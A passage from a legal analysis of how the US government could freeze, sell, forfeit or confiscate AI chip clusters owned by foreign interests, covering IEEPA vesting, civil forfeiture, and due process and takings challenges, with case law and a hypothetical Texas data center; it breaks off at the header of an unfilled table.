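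The American pension fund does better from a sale than from a long freeze. Its 45% share of the $320 million is $144 million. But the blocked account would be in the company's name, so the pension fund would need a license before it could receive its share. OFAC could grant that license at the time of the sale without releasing any money to the foreign investors.

The terms should also cover the models and data on the machines. The company still owns them, so technicians should remove or copy the storage drives before the buyer takes over. The buyer should agree not to resell the chips or rent computing time to the old owners. Otherwise the sovereign fund's government could regain access to the cluster as a customer.

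### Taking chips through the courts

Forfeiture would let the government keep the chips or sell them, but only if there has been an offense. Owning AI hardware is not an offense, even for a hostile foreign state, and neither is being a blocked person. A case against a cluster of chips would go roughly like this:

1. Investigators find evidence of a crime, such as smuggling, money laundering or a willful violation of sanctions, and connect the chips to it.
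2. Agents seize the chips, usually with a warrant from a judge.
3. Prosecutors either add forfeiture to a criminal case, where it depends on a conviction, or file a civil case against the property itself. A civil case can go ahead even if nobody is ever arrested.
4. The government gives notice, and anyone who says they own the chips or have a lien on them can file a claim.
5. In most civil cases the government must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Owners and lenders who did not know about the crime can usually defend their interests.
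6. If the government wins, title passes to the United States.

Forfeiting and selling an asset can take more than three years, as it did with the yacht *Amadea*. Fiji seized it at the United States' request in 2022, and the United States sailed it to California. Prosecutors said the yacht belonged to Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian billionaire under sanctions, and that payments for its upkeep had passed illegally through American banks. Another Russian, Eduard Khudainatov, said it was his. By early 2024 the yacht was costing the government about $740,000 a month in upkeep and insurance. The government asked to sell it before the case ended, but Judge Dale Ho refused because he did not find the costs excessive for such a yacht. In March 2025 he ruled that Khudainatov was only a front for the real owner and could not contest the forfeiture. The government put the yacht up for auction that September.

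Prosecutors would have a much better argument for an early sale of chips than for one of the *Amadea*. Federal rules let a judge approve an early sale if the property is losing value through deterioration, if it costs too much to keep, or for other good cause. The *Amadea*'s annual upkeep was about 3% of its estimated $300 million value. The example chips lose 20% of their original cost each year, and the rent adds another 7%. Obsolescence should count as good cause, though it isn't quite deterioration, since a stored chip works as well as it ever did.

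The government has already seized AI chips in smuggling cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation into illegal exports of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. A Houston-area company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of the chips. In a related scheme, workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. At the example's price of $50,000 per chip, $50 million would buy about 1,000 chips, or 2% of the example cluster.

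Smuggled chips are about the easiest to forfeit, because Congress has written forfeiture laws specifically for illegally exported goods. The chips themselves are the evidence, and a smuggler caught with false labels can hardly claim to be an innocent owner.

The example data center's chips would be much harder to forfeit, because the company bought them legally and has kept them in Texas. The government might have a case if the sovereign fund's engineers secretly ran the cluster after the freeze, which would violate IEEPA. Even then, the forfeiture law for sanctions violations mainly covers proceeds, such as customers' fees for computing time. To take the chips as well, prosecutors would probably have to show that the chips were involved in money laundering or bought with illegal proceeds.

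The wrong people could also lose the most. The company owns the chips, so if its managers broke the law, the pension fund would lose its investment along with the foreign shareholders and would have no separate claim to the chips. The foreign bank could still ask the court to protect its lien if it had not known about the violation. If the case took as long as the *Amadea*'s and the judge did not allow an early sale, the chips' book value would fall to about $830 million by the end. The bank would still be owed $1.5 billion, so even if the government won, the whole value of the chips could belong to the bank.

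## Confiscating chips during armed hostilities

Forfeiture requires an offense and can take years. Under the 2001 power, a President can take title to chips without proving a crime or going to court first, but the statute sets strict conditions.

### What the President has to establish

The President can confiscate property under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(1)(C) only when the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or a foreign country or foreign nationals have attacked it. Congress doesn't need to have declared war or approved the fighting.

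The United States is "engaged" in hostilities only until they end, so a President relying on this condition should sign the order before the fighting stops. An attack satisfies the other condition permanently, and the statutory text sets no deadline for responding to one, though a court might be skeptical of an order that came ten years later.

The text doesn't define hostilities, and Presidents sometimes have reasons to deny that they are taking place. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a President to end American involvement in hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves it. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to hostilities under that law. An administration that took this view of a bombing campaign and then confiscated the other side's chips would have to explain why the campaign counted as hostilities under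 one statute but not the other.

The chips must also be under American jurisdiction, as any chips in Texas are. The hardest condition to meet is that the President must determine that the owner "planned, authorized, aided, or engaged in" the hostilities or attack against the United States.

The chips must also belong to the foreign party involved in the hostilities or attack. A foreign bank's lien on the chips is enough for a freeze, but it doesn't make them the bank's property, so the President can't confiscate them on the basis of the lien, even if the bank paid for the attack.

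The chips themselves need not have any connection to the fighting. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001), an analysis of the USA PATRIOT Act, contrasted this power with ordinary forfeiture, which takes property tied to the offense, such as untaxed whiskey or a rum runner's ship. Under the 2001 power, the government can take a cluster because of what its owner did elsewhere, even if the cluster was used only to train a translation model.

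The analysis found confiscation during armed hostilities constitutionally awkward. Under old English law, felons and traitors forfeited everything they owned, and their heirs could not inherit through them. The Constitution restricts that penalty for treason, and in 1790 Congress banned it for federal crimes. But in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld a similar power in the Trading with the Enemy Act without mentioning this objection. The objection looks especially weak for a foreign state's chips, because the framers most disliked the punishment of heirs, and a state has no heirs.

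The analysis also noted that the PATRIOT Act gives innocent owners a defense, although the government may show the judge classified evidence in secret.

### What the government may do with vested chips

Whoever receives title from the President may use or sell the chips. So the Energy Department could run a confiscated cluster for its own research, or the President could give title to a private operator and set the terms.

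The statute requires the recipient to deal with the property "for the benefit of the United States", but this limit is loose. In 2003 President George W. Bush determined that spending confiscated Iraqi money on Iraq met this requirement. On that reading, a President could probably give the chips to an ally or have them destroyed if he found that doing so would serve American interests.

Because the building belongs to an American landlord, the government would need the tenant's lease as well as the chips to keep a cluster running where it is. The lease is property too, so the President could vest it along with the chips, presumably with the duty to pay rent. That would be much cheaper than leaving the chips without power while officials looked for another site.

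The President could probably confiscate the model weights on the servers as well. IEEPA's exemption for information limits the President's control over imports and exports, and an order transferring files already in Texas involves neither. But taking title to a file doesn't erase the owner's other copies, so an owner with a backup abroad would still have the model.

### How Congress arrived at the text

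The Justice Department's *Attorney General Ashcroft's Draft Anti-Terrorism Package* (2001), dated nine days after the September 11 attacks, proposed this power. According to the package, the provision would restore the vesting authority that Presidents had until 1977, but "only in the limited circumstances" of military hostilities or an attack. It was meant for "unconventional warfare" in which Congress had not formally declared war.

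The House Judiciary Committee wanted a narrower power. On October 3, it voted 36–0 for its own version of the bill, which it explained in *Provide Appropriate Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism (PATRIOT) Act* (2001). The table compares that version with the law.

| | The committee's bill | The law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| When the power is available | Congress has authorized force by statute, or there has been an armed attack on the United States | The United States is engaged in armed hostilities, or foreigners have attacked it |
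| Whose property the President may take | Foreigners against whom the statute allows force, or who took part in the armed attack | Foreigners who took part in the hostilities or attack |
| Who decides how to spend the money | Congress, by a further statute | The President |

The committee published its report on October 11. The next day, according to the Congressional Research Service, the House replaced the bill's entire text with that of another bill. The enacted paragraph is much closer to what the Justice Department had asked for.

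Under the committee's bill, a President who ordered airstrikes on his own authority could not have taken the other side's chips unless there had also been an armed attack on the United States. Under the law as enacted, hostilities that he starts himself can meet the requirement. The bill would also have given Congress control of the proceeds from any chips the government sold, but not of chips that an agency kept and used.

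### The Iraqi money

Casey and colleagues could identify only one use of the confiscation power, against Iraq. President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13290 on March 20, 2003, as the invasion began. The order appears with his message to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Confiscating and Vesting Certain Iraqi Property* (2003). He relied on the emergency his father had declared in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, instead of declaring a new one.

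In the brief order, Bush determined that the United States and Iraq were "engaged in armed hostilities" and that confiscation was in the American interest. He vested in the Treasury all blocked funds held in the United States in the names of the Iraqi government, its central bank, two other Iraqi banks and the state oil marketing organization. The order identified the funds by account and gave no total.

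Bush did not separately find that the banks or the oil marketer had planned or aided the fighting. He treated them as parts of the Iraqi state, which was plainly at war. That approach helps a government that wants to confiscate a state-owned company's chips. But no court ruled on whether treating them this way was enough, and it would be a poor model for a company only partly owned by the state.

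The order exempted money that Iraq had used for diplomatic or consular purposes and that treaties or American law protected. It also exempted money that creditors were collecting under a 2002 law for victims of terrorism, if they had a judgment and a court writ to enforce it by the date of the order. Bush told Congress he was using the power "in a limited way" to spare third parties.

In 2003, President George W. Bush ordered the confiscation of Iraqi government funds, intending the money for the Iraqi people and for rebuilding the country. The order authorized the Treasury to confiscate any other property of the Iraqi government, but it took only funds, so there is no real precedent for how the US government would take over machines that need power, cooling and staff.

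A later order, Executive Order 13303, exempted Iraqi oil and the Development Fund for Iraq from the vesting order, according to the text on govinfo. In August 2003, *Executive Order 13315* (Bush, 2003) blocked the property of the former regime, its senior officials and their families. It cited both IEEPA and a UN Security Council resolution.

The inclusion of families illustrates the owner requirement. A President can freeze the account of a minister's daughter because of a foreign interest and a declared threat. But to take her money under the 2001 power, he would have to determine that she had personally helped in the hostilities or that the money was really her father's.

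#### The creditors who came too late

The families of George Smith and Timothy Soulas, who died in the World Trade Center, tried to collect from the Iraqi money. They had sued Iraq, which didn't appear in court. The trial judge concluded that they had shown, "albeit barely", that Iraq had supported Al Qaeda, and held Iraq responsible for about $63.5 million in damages. The 2002 law let people with such judgments collect from a terrorist party's "blocked assets".

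The plaintiffs lost because their judgment became final on July 14, 2003, almost four months after Bush's order. In the Second Circuit's *Smith v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* (2003), Judge Katzmann held that the money stopped being a blocked asset once the Treasury owned it. He reasoned that the 2002 law entitled victims to collect from whatever was still blocked when they won, but did not require the President to keep anything blocked for them.

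The trial court, the Southern District of New York, noted in *Smith v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* that the government was about to transfer the money to Iraq for reconstruction. The appeals court acted quickly, hearing the case on September 29 and ruling for the government the same day. It published its reasons on October 3. Because the families had no judgment when Bush signed the order, the court did not have to decide whether the Constitution would have entitled them to compensation.

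A landlord with unpaid rent could easily end up in the same position. Rockefeller Center waited five months for OFAC's permission to sue. If the President took title to the tenant's property during a wait like that, the landlord would have no judgment and nothing left to collect from. Even a landlord with a judgment would depend on the President to include an exemption like Bush's, because the 2001 power doesn't require one.

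### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

There is no clear sign that President Trump has used the 2001 power in either of the 2026 conflicts where it seems most relevant. The United States took military action against Venezuela, and on February 28 it and Israel began attacking Iran, which fought back.

In July, Trump vowed to use frozen Iranian money to pay for future damage to shipping. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, objected to using the money for "unrelated future claims", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Iran Warns US Asset Grab Will Unleash Chaos* (2026).

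Araghchi's objection would be good against a peacetime freeze, which doesn't let a President spend the money, but it is much weaker against the 2001 power. That power requires a guilty owner and a benefit to the United States, but the money needn't be connected to the bills it pays. If Trump wanted to carry out his threat during the fighting, a vesting order like Bush's would have been the obvious way, at least for money under American jurisdiction.

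But vesting also limits a President's ability to bargain. He can loosen and tighten sanctions for as long as he wants something from the other side. Once he has taken title to frozen money and spent it, he can no longer offer to give it back. By late July, for example, the Treasury had eased sanctions on Iranian oil and then quickly reversed itself, a sequence that Alpert (2026) set out to explain in *Expert Q&A*. In August the White House announced a campaign to cut Iran's remaining economic lifelines (*Operation Economic Outcast*, 2026), and freezes and trade bans can do that without any change of ownership.

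### The text applied to four cases

#### A hostile state's own cluster

Suppose the defense ministry of a country fighting the United States owns 20,000 chips in a rented hall in Virginia. The power fits this case best because there are armed hostilities, the owner is engaged in them, and the chips are on American soil. The President could sign an order modeled on Bush's within days, even if the ministry had used the chips only for weather forecasts.

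Confiscation is slightly harder to justify if a state-owned company holds the chips. Bush's order supports treating such a company as part of the state. A careful President would still include in a new order a sentence finding that the company had aided the war effort, since this has no downside and would remove the best argument against the order.

#### A company that stayed out of the fighting

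If the chips belong to a private video game company from the same country, the President can freeze them but can't take them under the 2001 power, because being from an enemy country doesn't by itself count as aiding its war. TWEA's vesting clause doesn't require the owner to have aided the war, but it applies only in a declared war.

Much depends on how broadly "aided" is read. A company that rented computing power to the army's drone units has clearly aided the hostilities. The government could argue that the game company has too, because its taxes help fund the army. But every business in the country pays taxes, so on that reading the owner requirement would exclude almost nobody, and Congress would have had no reason to include it.

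Most AI companies would fall between these two. One that sells the same language model to hospitals, banks and the general staff may not know what the officers use it for. A finding that the company aided the hostilities would probably hold up if the officers use the model to choose targets, but it would look like a pretext if they use it to write routine letters.

The word also covers companies from countries that aren't at war with the United States. If a firm in a neutral state sells the enemy AI-analyzed satellite images of American bases, it has aided the hostilities, so the President could take its chips in Texas.

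#### A cyberattack

Suppose hackers working for a foreign state cut off electricity to several American states for a week, and hospital patients die. Neither country fires a shot. This would be hard to call "armed hostilities", so the government would have to rely on the other condition, that a foreign country has attacked the United States.

The text favors the government here because it requires only that the United States has been "attacked", whereas the House committee's bill required an "armed attack". But that change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the House replaced the entire bill at once and may not have considered this particular word.

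The argument against the government is that "attacked" should be read narrowly because it appears beside "armed hostilities" in a provision about war. Computer security specialists call almost any intrusion an attack, including a theft of passwords. The Justice Department described the provision as an exercise of Congress's war power, which suggests that Congress meant something more violent. After the Supreme Court's tariff decision, judges may also hesitate to read a broad power to confiscate property into an ambiguous word.

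The most sensible test is whether the damage resembles what a bomb could do. A week-long blackout that kills people would pass. Ransomware that closes one hospital is debatable, especially if nobody is hurt. Stealing the weights of an American company's best model would probably fail, even if the theft cost billions of dollars, because espionage takes something without destroying it.

The President would also have to decide who caused the blackout. If he attributes it to a foreign state, he can take that state's chips. If he can trace it only to a criminal gang, the attack still counts, because the text covers attacks by "foreign nationals". But he can then take only the property of the gang and those who helped it, and a gang is unlikely to own a large cluster in Texas.

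#### An American strike on a data center abroad

In the last case, the United States strikes first, bombing a data center abroad because it believes the private company that owns it is training a dangerous model there. The company also has 10,000 chips in Texas, and the President wants to take title to them the same week.

A large enough strike would make the United States "engaged in armed hostilities". The statute applies no matter who started them, and Bush vested Iraq's money at the start of the US invasion. But the president can confiscate property only if its owner planned, authorized, aided or engaged in hostilities *against the United States*. A company does none of these things by training a dangerous model or having its building destroyed by American planes, though the training may well be a good reason for a freeze.

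If the company's home country retaliates with force, the President can confiscate that country's property, and the company's too if the company assists in the retaliation. If the country doesn't retaliate, the 2001 power doesn't cover the company's chips in Texas. This is an odd result, because an owner who has lost one data center keeps title to the other by accepting the loss but can lose both by assisting in retaliation. It also means that a President can't use a single airstrike to turn a freeze on a private owner's hardware into a confiscation.

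The government could reply that the company had been helping its state prepare for a conflict all along, and that the model was part of the preparation. This argument might succeed with good evidence, particularly if the state had already used the company's models against American targets. In that case the company's earlier conduct would justify the order, and the strike would add very little to the government's case.

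### Taking the foreign stakes in the example data center

Suppose the state behind the sovereign fund is at war with the United States, and the President wants to take title to the 50,000 chips in the example data center. The chips belong to the company, a Delaware corporation. The 2001 power applies only to the property of a "foreign person, foreign organization, or foreign country". An American company is none of these, so the President can't take title to the chips directly, though he could easily freeze them.

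He can take what the guilty foreigners themselves own, which is shares and a loan.

| Whom the President finds responsible | What he can vest | What the government gains over the chips |
|---|---|---|
| The sovereign fund | 45% of the shares | As many votes as the American pension fund, and no title |
| The sovereign fund and the second investor | 55% of the shares | Control of the board, while the company keeps title |
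| The foreign bank | The $1.5 billion loan and the lien | The right to claim the chips if the company defaults |
| The company itself | Nothing under the 2001 power | None, though a freeze or forfeiture may still be possible |

The shares could be nearly as useful to the government as the chips. With 55% of them, it could elect directors who would rent the whole cluster to federal agencies. With 45%, it could do the same if the pension fund agreed, and the fund may well prefer having the government as a partner to a two-year freeze. The directors would still have duties to the pension fund, so the government would have to pay a fair price for the machines or the computing time.

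If the bank belonged to the enemy state, the government could get the chips by vesting the loan. A freeze stops the company's income, so it would probably miss its loan payments within months. The government, as the new lender, could then claim the chips as security. If the chips were worth $2 billion by then and the company owed $1.5 billion, the government would have to leave the remaining $500 million to the shareholders. The company would certainly argue that the government's freeze had caused the default, and a judge might agree.

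If the same state backed both the fund and the bank, the President could vest interests worth $1.95 billion, or 78% of the hardware's original value, without taking title to any of the chips. If the bank was innocent, its lien would survive, and any government agency that bought the chips would have to deal with the lien as any other buyer would.

If the sovereign fund had instead bought 22,500 of the chips directly, the President could vest those and leave the rest alone. Holding chips through an American company therefore gives a foreign state some protection, but mostly because the company has American co-owners. If the state owned all of the company's shares, the President could vest them all, and the US government would control the chips as completely as if it had taken the chips directly.

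## Defending the order in court

The foreign investors in the example data center would probably sue over a freeze, a forced sale or a vesting order, and the company, the bank, the landlord and the customers might too. They could argue that the order goes beyond what IEEPA allows or lacks evidence, that the government gave them no chance to respond, that it seized property without a warrant, or that it owes them compensation. The government wins most of these cases. When it loses, the judge is more likely to order it to explain its decision than to return the chips.

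Compensation claims above $10,000 go to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can't lift a freeze. The other claims start in an ordinary federal trial court, so an owner who wants both compensation and an end to the freeze may need two lawsuits.

### Challenging the order under the statute

Anyone on OFAC's sanctions list can ask OFAC any number of times to reconsider, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in 2024. OFAC's rules set no deadline for an answer. If OFAC refuses, the blocked party can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on challenges to federal agencies. The judge normally reviews the record OFAC relied on, without a trial, and decides whether OFAC's decision was "arbitrary or capricious". A successful challenger usually gets a new decision from OFAC, which may be the same as the old one.

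In 2024 OFAC froze the property of Axel Diegelmann and his son Fritz, German traders who had bought gold bars and other precious metals from Russian clients. OFAC treated this as operating in Russia's metals and mining sector. The D.C. Circuit upheld the freeze in July 2026 in *Diegelmann v. Bessent*, describing review in national security cases as "extremely deferential".

The judges interpreted "procuring" the same way OFAC did, but without deferring to the agency. The traders had a better argument, that a refined gold bar is no longer a "geological material", but the appeals court refused to consider it because they hadn't raised it in the trial court. A chip owner should therefore contest every definition from the start.

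Since *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference in 2024, judges have interpreted IEEPA's unclear words for themselves. But they still largely accept OFAC's view of what the owner did, which is why Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions* (2026) found sanctions challenges as hard to win as before.

The change has helped challengers at least once. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in Texas, held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that OFAC could not sanction Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The case depended on whether programs that nobody can alter are "property", as Gursoy explains in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The court decided this independently, and Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* gives its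 test as whether a thing is "capable of being owned". Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) notes that such defeats for OFAC are rare.

AI chips easily pass that test. *Van Loon* is more useful to an owner who disputes the foreign interest, because a Texas judge would now decide independently whether a contingent loan or a 2% shareholding counts as one. Huang (2026) argues that courts should check OFAC's overreach even though Congress could clarify the statutes. But even a strict judge would be of little help to the example company, because a foreign state's fund owns 45% of it and a foreign bank has a lien on every chip.

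The drafting of the order also affects how the company can challenge it. The APA covers agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not one. If the President names the company in the order, the company can't use the APA to attack his finding, but it can still argue that he exceeded IEEPA or violated the Constitution. In *Vassiliades v. Blinken*, the adult children of a man under Russia sanctions argued that their relationship to him wasn't grounds under IEEPA for freezing their assets. The judge agreed to decide the question over the government's objection, though this did little to help the children.

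The U.S. Supreme Court's tariff decision shows that this kind of argument can succeed when a President claims a power that IEEPA doesn't grant. The argument would be promising against a vesting order issued without hostilities, but weak against an ordinary freeze.

#### Trying to suspend the freeze

The normal route for challenging a sanctions listing can be slow, as Kamaluddin Nabizada's case shows. The government put him on its counterterrorism list in May 2022. He asked OFAC to reconsider that October, and OFAC refused in 2024. Global Sanctions' *US District Court rejects Afghan sanctions delisting application* (2026) reports that he lost in the trial court on September 1, 2026, more than four years after the listing.

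A chip owner can't wait that long and would ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends an order while the case continues. Francesca Albanese's husband and daughter won one in May 2026, when a trial judge found that US sanctions against her probably violated her freedom of speech. The government had sanctioned Albanese, an Italian who reports to the United Nations on the Palestinian territories, for urging the International Criminal Court to prosecute Israelis and Americans.

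The injunction lasted about a month. On June 15, the D.C. Circuit let the government enforce the sanctions again during the appeal, as long as it honored two licenses OFAC had given the family (*Cali v. Trump*, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the government's foreign policy and security interests were weighty and the family's interim losses were modest.

The owner of a $2.5 billion cluster would lose far more, but mostly money, and courts are reluctant to suspend government action over financial losses alone. The owner might have a better chance with a narrower request, such as permission to preserve the machines or run them for customers OFAC approves.

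### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without "due process of law". The leading case for a foreign-backed company involves Ralls, a Delaware corporation with two Chinese owners. Ralls bought four wind farm companies in Oregon, near a Navy site. In September 2012 President Obama used section 721 of the Defense Production Act to order Ralls to sell them. President Biden later used the same law against MineOne's computers.

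In the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), Judge Henderson held that courts could not second-guess the President's view that Ralls's purchase was dangerous, but that the President should have given Ralls notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it before he decided. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), no appeals court had previously required this in a review of a foreign investment. The government argued that Ralls had taken the risk by buying without approval. Henderson answered that Ralls owned the projects under state law and that the possibility of a federal order didn't weaken its ownership.

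The example company is in much the same position, because it is a Delaware corporation that owns its chips under state law. The main difference is timing. Courts let OFAC freeze assets first and explain later because of the risk of "asset flight". That reason no longer applies once the machines are offline and the landlord is guarding them, so a judge would probably expect the government to hear the company before ordering a sale.

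OFAC must also explain a freeze within a reasonable time. In February 2004 it froze the assets of an Oregon charity, Al Haramain, while it investigated links to terrorism. It gave no reasons for seven months. The only item it specifically asked for was a copy of a Koran that the charity had distributed, so the charity had to guess what it had done wrong. A press release then gave only one of the three reasons OFAC eventually relied on.

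In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. US Department of Treasury* (2012), Judge Graber of the Ninth Circuit held that OFAC's inadequate notice to the charity violated due process. The charity still lost, because it had to show that better notice could plausibly have changed the outcome, and Graber was confident that it would not have. The federal trial court in Ohio had found a similar violation in *KindHearts v. Geithner*, where OFAC gave another charity no reasons until about 34 months after the freeze.

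A chip owner that can rebut OFAC's reasons could do better in court than Al Haramain did. Suppose OFAC froze the example cluster because it wrongly believed that the sovereign fund owned half of the second investor, which would put the company over the 50% line. The company could correct the mistake with a few pages of ownership records if OFAC stated its reason, but if OFAC kept the reason secret, $2.5 billion of hardware might sit idle because of a clerical mistake. OFAC can protect itself with little effort by sending the company a statement of reasons and the unclassified record in the first week or two.

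### Evidence that only the judge sees

Since 2001, IEEPA has allowed the government to show classified evidence to the reviewing judge in private. The owner and its lawyers don't see it, so they can't argue about what it means. The provision itself creates no right to court review.

Finally, the Diegelmanns, father and son, argued that their purchases had too little connection to Russia. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in a single sentence that referred only to the classified record, whose contents the Diegelmanns may never learn.

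Like other courts, Graber accepted that OFAC may use secret evidence. But she repeated the Ninth Circuit's earlier warning that few procedures are more likely to cause mistakes. She therefore required OFAC to reduce the unfairness where it safely could, by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. When OFAC complained that this would be too much work, Graber pointed out that it had already written a three-page summary for KindHearts.

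In a case about AI hardware, the secret evidence would often concern who used the cluster. The company's logs might disprove an accusation, but 50,000 chips produce too many to search without knowing what to look for. A summary that named the suspected user and the months in question would be enough for the company to search them, and would reveal little about how the government found out.

### Whether a freeze needs a warrant

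The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant, based on probable cause, before the government seizes property. OFAC doesn't get warrants for its freezes. In Al Haramain's case it argued that it couldn't, because it doesn't know in advance where a target's assets are. Graber rejected that argument, holding that OFAC could freeze the assets first in an emergency and get the warrant afterwards. The judge in *KindHearts* had also found a warrantless freeze unconstitutional.

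Trial judges in Washington had earlier held that a freeze isn't a seizure, because the government doesn't take possession of the property. The Export Law Blog called that rationale strained, and it does leave out the effect of a freeze on a business. But it fits a data center fairly well, since the servers stay in the same racks and the government may never touch them. The Supreme Court had no chance to settle the disagreement in Al Haramain's case, because the government decided in June 2012 not to appeal, according to the Charity & Security Network.

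Graber limited her ruling to an American organization inside the United States that OFAC itself had listed. She left open whether the rule covers foreign entities or "designations by executive order". The example company is American, but the President could name it in his own order and argue that the ruling doesn't apply. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in Texas, which is outside the Ninth Circuit.

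The government could avoid the Fourth Amendment argument by getting a warrant. OFAC's reason for not getting one, that it doesn't know what assets it will find, doesn't apply to a cluster at a known address with a serial number on every server. Deciding what the warrant should establish would be harder, because having a foreign shareholder isn't a crime. An owner who won on this point might gain very little, because Judge Graber left the trial court to decide what remedy the charity should get, "if any", and the government might be able to fix the violation by getting a warrant later.

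### Compensation for a freeze

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts have generally held that a freeze is not a taking, even if the owner loses everything. Trial courts rejected takings claims from Holy Land and Global Relief, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Chris Paradissiotis, a Cypriot, had options to buy 2,250 shares in the American company Coastal. In 1991 OFAC listed him as an agent of Libya because he was a director of a company that Libya controlled. OFAC refused his repeated applications for a license to sell or exercise the options, and they expired in March 1997. In the Federal Circuit's *Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002), Judge Bryson held that the government owed him nothing, writing that "[e]conomic sanctions would hardly be sanctions" if their targets could be compensated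 for their losses.

The ruling is especially bad for chip owners because it rejected the remedy they would want. Paradissiotis argued that OFAC should have let him exercise the options and kept the proceeds in a blocked account. The owner of an aging cluster would similarly want a quick sale, with the money held until the dispute is over. Bryson replied that sanctions are also meant to stop the target from profiting, so OFAC didn't have to preserve the value of the options. OFAC may sell frozen chips early, but the owner probably can't force it to.

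The same principle covers people who merely did business with the target. In *Chang v. United States* (U.S. Claims Court, 1987), six people who had worked in Libya claimed compensation because American sanctions had made their employment contracts worthless. They lost on appeal in 1988. A customer who had prepaid for computing time would have the same problem, and the landlord would also have to overcome the decision on the Yugoslav offices.

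The foreign bank would have a better claim if OFAC cancelled the bank's lien to make a sale easier. A lien is a present right in the chips, and the bank, unlike the creditors in *Dames & Moore*, acquired its lien before the freeze. OFAC could avoid most of this risk by transferring the lien from the chips to the sale proceeds.

### Compensation for friends and enemies

Vesting is a different matter, because the government gets the property. Whether it has to pay depends on who the owner was.

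In a declared war, Congress can take an enemy's property without compensation, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1926. In *Stoehr v. Wallace* (1921), the Court had already upheld the wartime seizure of shares that officials believed to be German-owned. The government didn't have to prove who owned them to a judge first, because TWEA let an owner who wasn't an enemy sue to get the property back.

Foreigners from friendly countries have a right to compensation when the government takes their property. In 1917 the United States requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships. A lower court dismissed the company's claim because the United States didn't recognize the Soviet government. The Supreme Court reversed in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) and held that the Fifth Amendment protects an "alien friend". Judge Katsas still relied on the case in 2026.

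*Silesian-American Corp. v. Clark* (1947) is even closer to the example. The government had vested foreign-held shares in a Delaware company, and Swiss banks claimed an interest in them. The Supreme Court upheld the vesting but assumed that the government would compensate any friendly foreigners who lost property. A President could therefore vest property before compensation claims are settled.

The law is less clear under the 2001 power, which doesn't require a declared war. Courts apparently haven't decided whether a foreigner who "aided" hostilities counts as an enemy with no right to payment. The government has a good argument if the owner is a state fighting the United States, and a weaker one if the owner is a private company that supplied software.

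If the President vests the bank's $1.5 billion loan and a judge later finds that the bank had nothing to do with the fighting, the Treasury could owe $1.5 billion plus interest, even if the chips that secured the loan have become almost worthless by then. A mistaken freeze would probably cost the Treasury nothing.

### Hardware that ages while it waits

A chip owner's best argument is that a long freeze on such short-lived property amounts to confiscation. The example cluster's book value falls by a fifth of its original cost each year, so after a five-year freeze the owner would get back equipment with no book value, whereas the owner of a frozen gold bar would still have gold. The Supreme Court has treated a regulation that removes all economic value from land as a taking, and the chip owner would ask the court to apply the same rule here.

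In the closest case, customs officers seized 20,923 processor cooling fans from importers in 1997 and 1998 because they suspected that the safety marks were counterfeit. The Justice Department waited until October 2002 to file a forfeiture case and dropped it a year later. By then the fans, which had been worth about $125,000, were obsolete and worth about $41,000 as scrap.

In the Federal Circuit's *Acadia Technology, Inc. v. United States* (2006), Judge Bryson, who had also decided Paradissiotis's case, held that the government's seizure and holding of the importers' fans wasn't a taking. The importers couldn't rely on the Supreme Court's rule about land, because the decision that set out that rule also warned owners of movable goods that new regulations might make them worthless. Bryson added that the importers could have asked a court to make the government either file its forfeiture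 case or return the fans. Chip owners should act just as early, though a freeze involves no forfeiture case for a judge to speed up.

Being innocent doesn't help an owner much either. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), the government held an innocent company's drugs as evidence until they expired, and the company got no compensation.

These were police seizures rather than sanctions, and a more recent one gives owners some hope. Drug investigators had lawfully seized two cars from Brodrick Jenkins, and an impound lot sold them after his conviction. In the Federal Circuit's *Jenkins v. United States* (2023), Judge Dyk held that the government's immunity ends when it no longer needs the property, and sent the case back to the trial court to settle the facts. A chip owner could argue that a freeze likewise becomes a taking once the threat has passed.

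In 1970, an appeals court warned that blocking foreign assets indefinitely could raise a taking issue. But the Congressional Research Service's *International Conflict and Property Rights* also cites a case in which an 18-year freeze on a Cuban company's assets was not a taking. A long freeze may be acceptable if the hostility between the countries lasts as long.

The government's best reply is that it gained nothing, that the chips would have aged anyway, and that the whole purpose of the freeze is to keep a hostile owner from using them. Paradissiotis lost the full value of his options, so a large loss can't by itself establish a taking. The government should win on this argument if the case involves a two-year freeze on a hostile state's cluster.

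This defense is less convincing in three situations. If officials license an operator to run the chips for federal agencies, the government is using the property. If they admit that the threat is over but keep the chips as leverage in another dispute, they have lost their justification. And an investor who bought shares years before the dispute can argue that the freeze was unforeseeable, whereas Paradissiotis became a director four years after the Libya sanctions took effect.

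Even a good claim may succeed too late. The table applies the lengths of six cases to the example cluster, which cost $2.5 billion. All the rulings except Nabizada's are from appeals courts.

| Case | Time from the government's action to the ruling | Book value of the chips by then |
|---|---|---|
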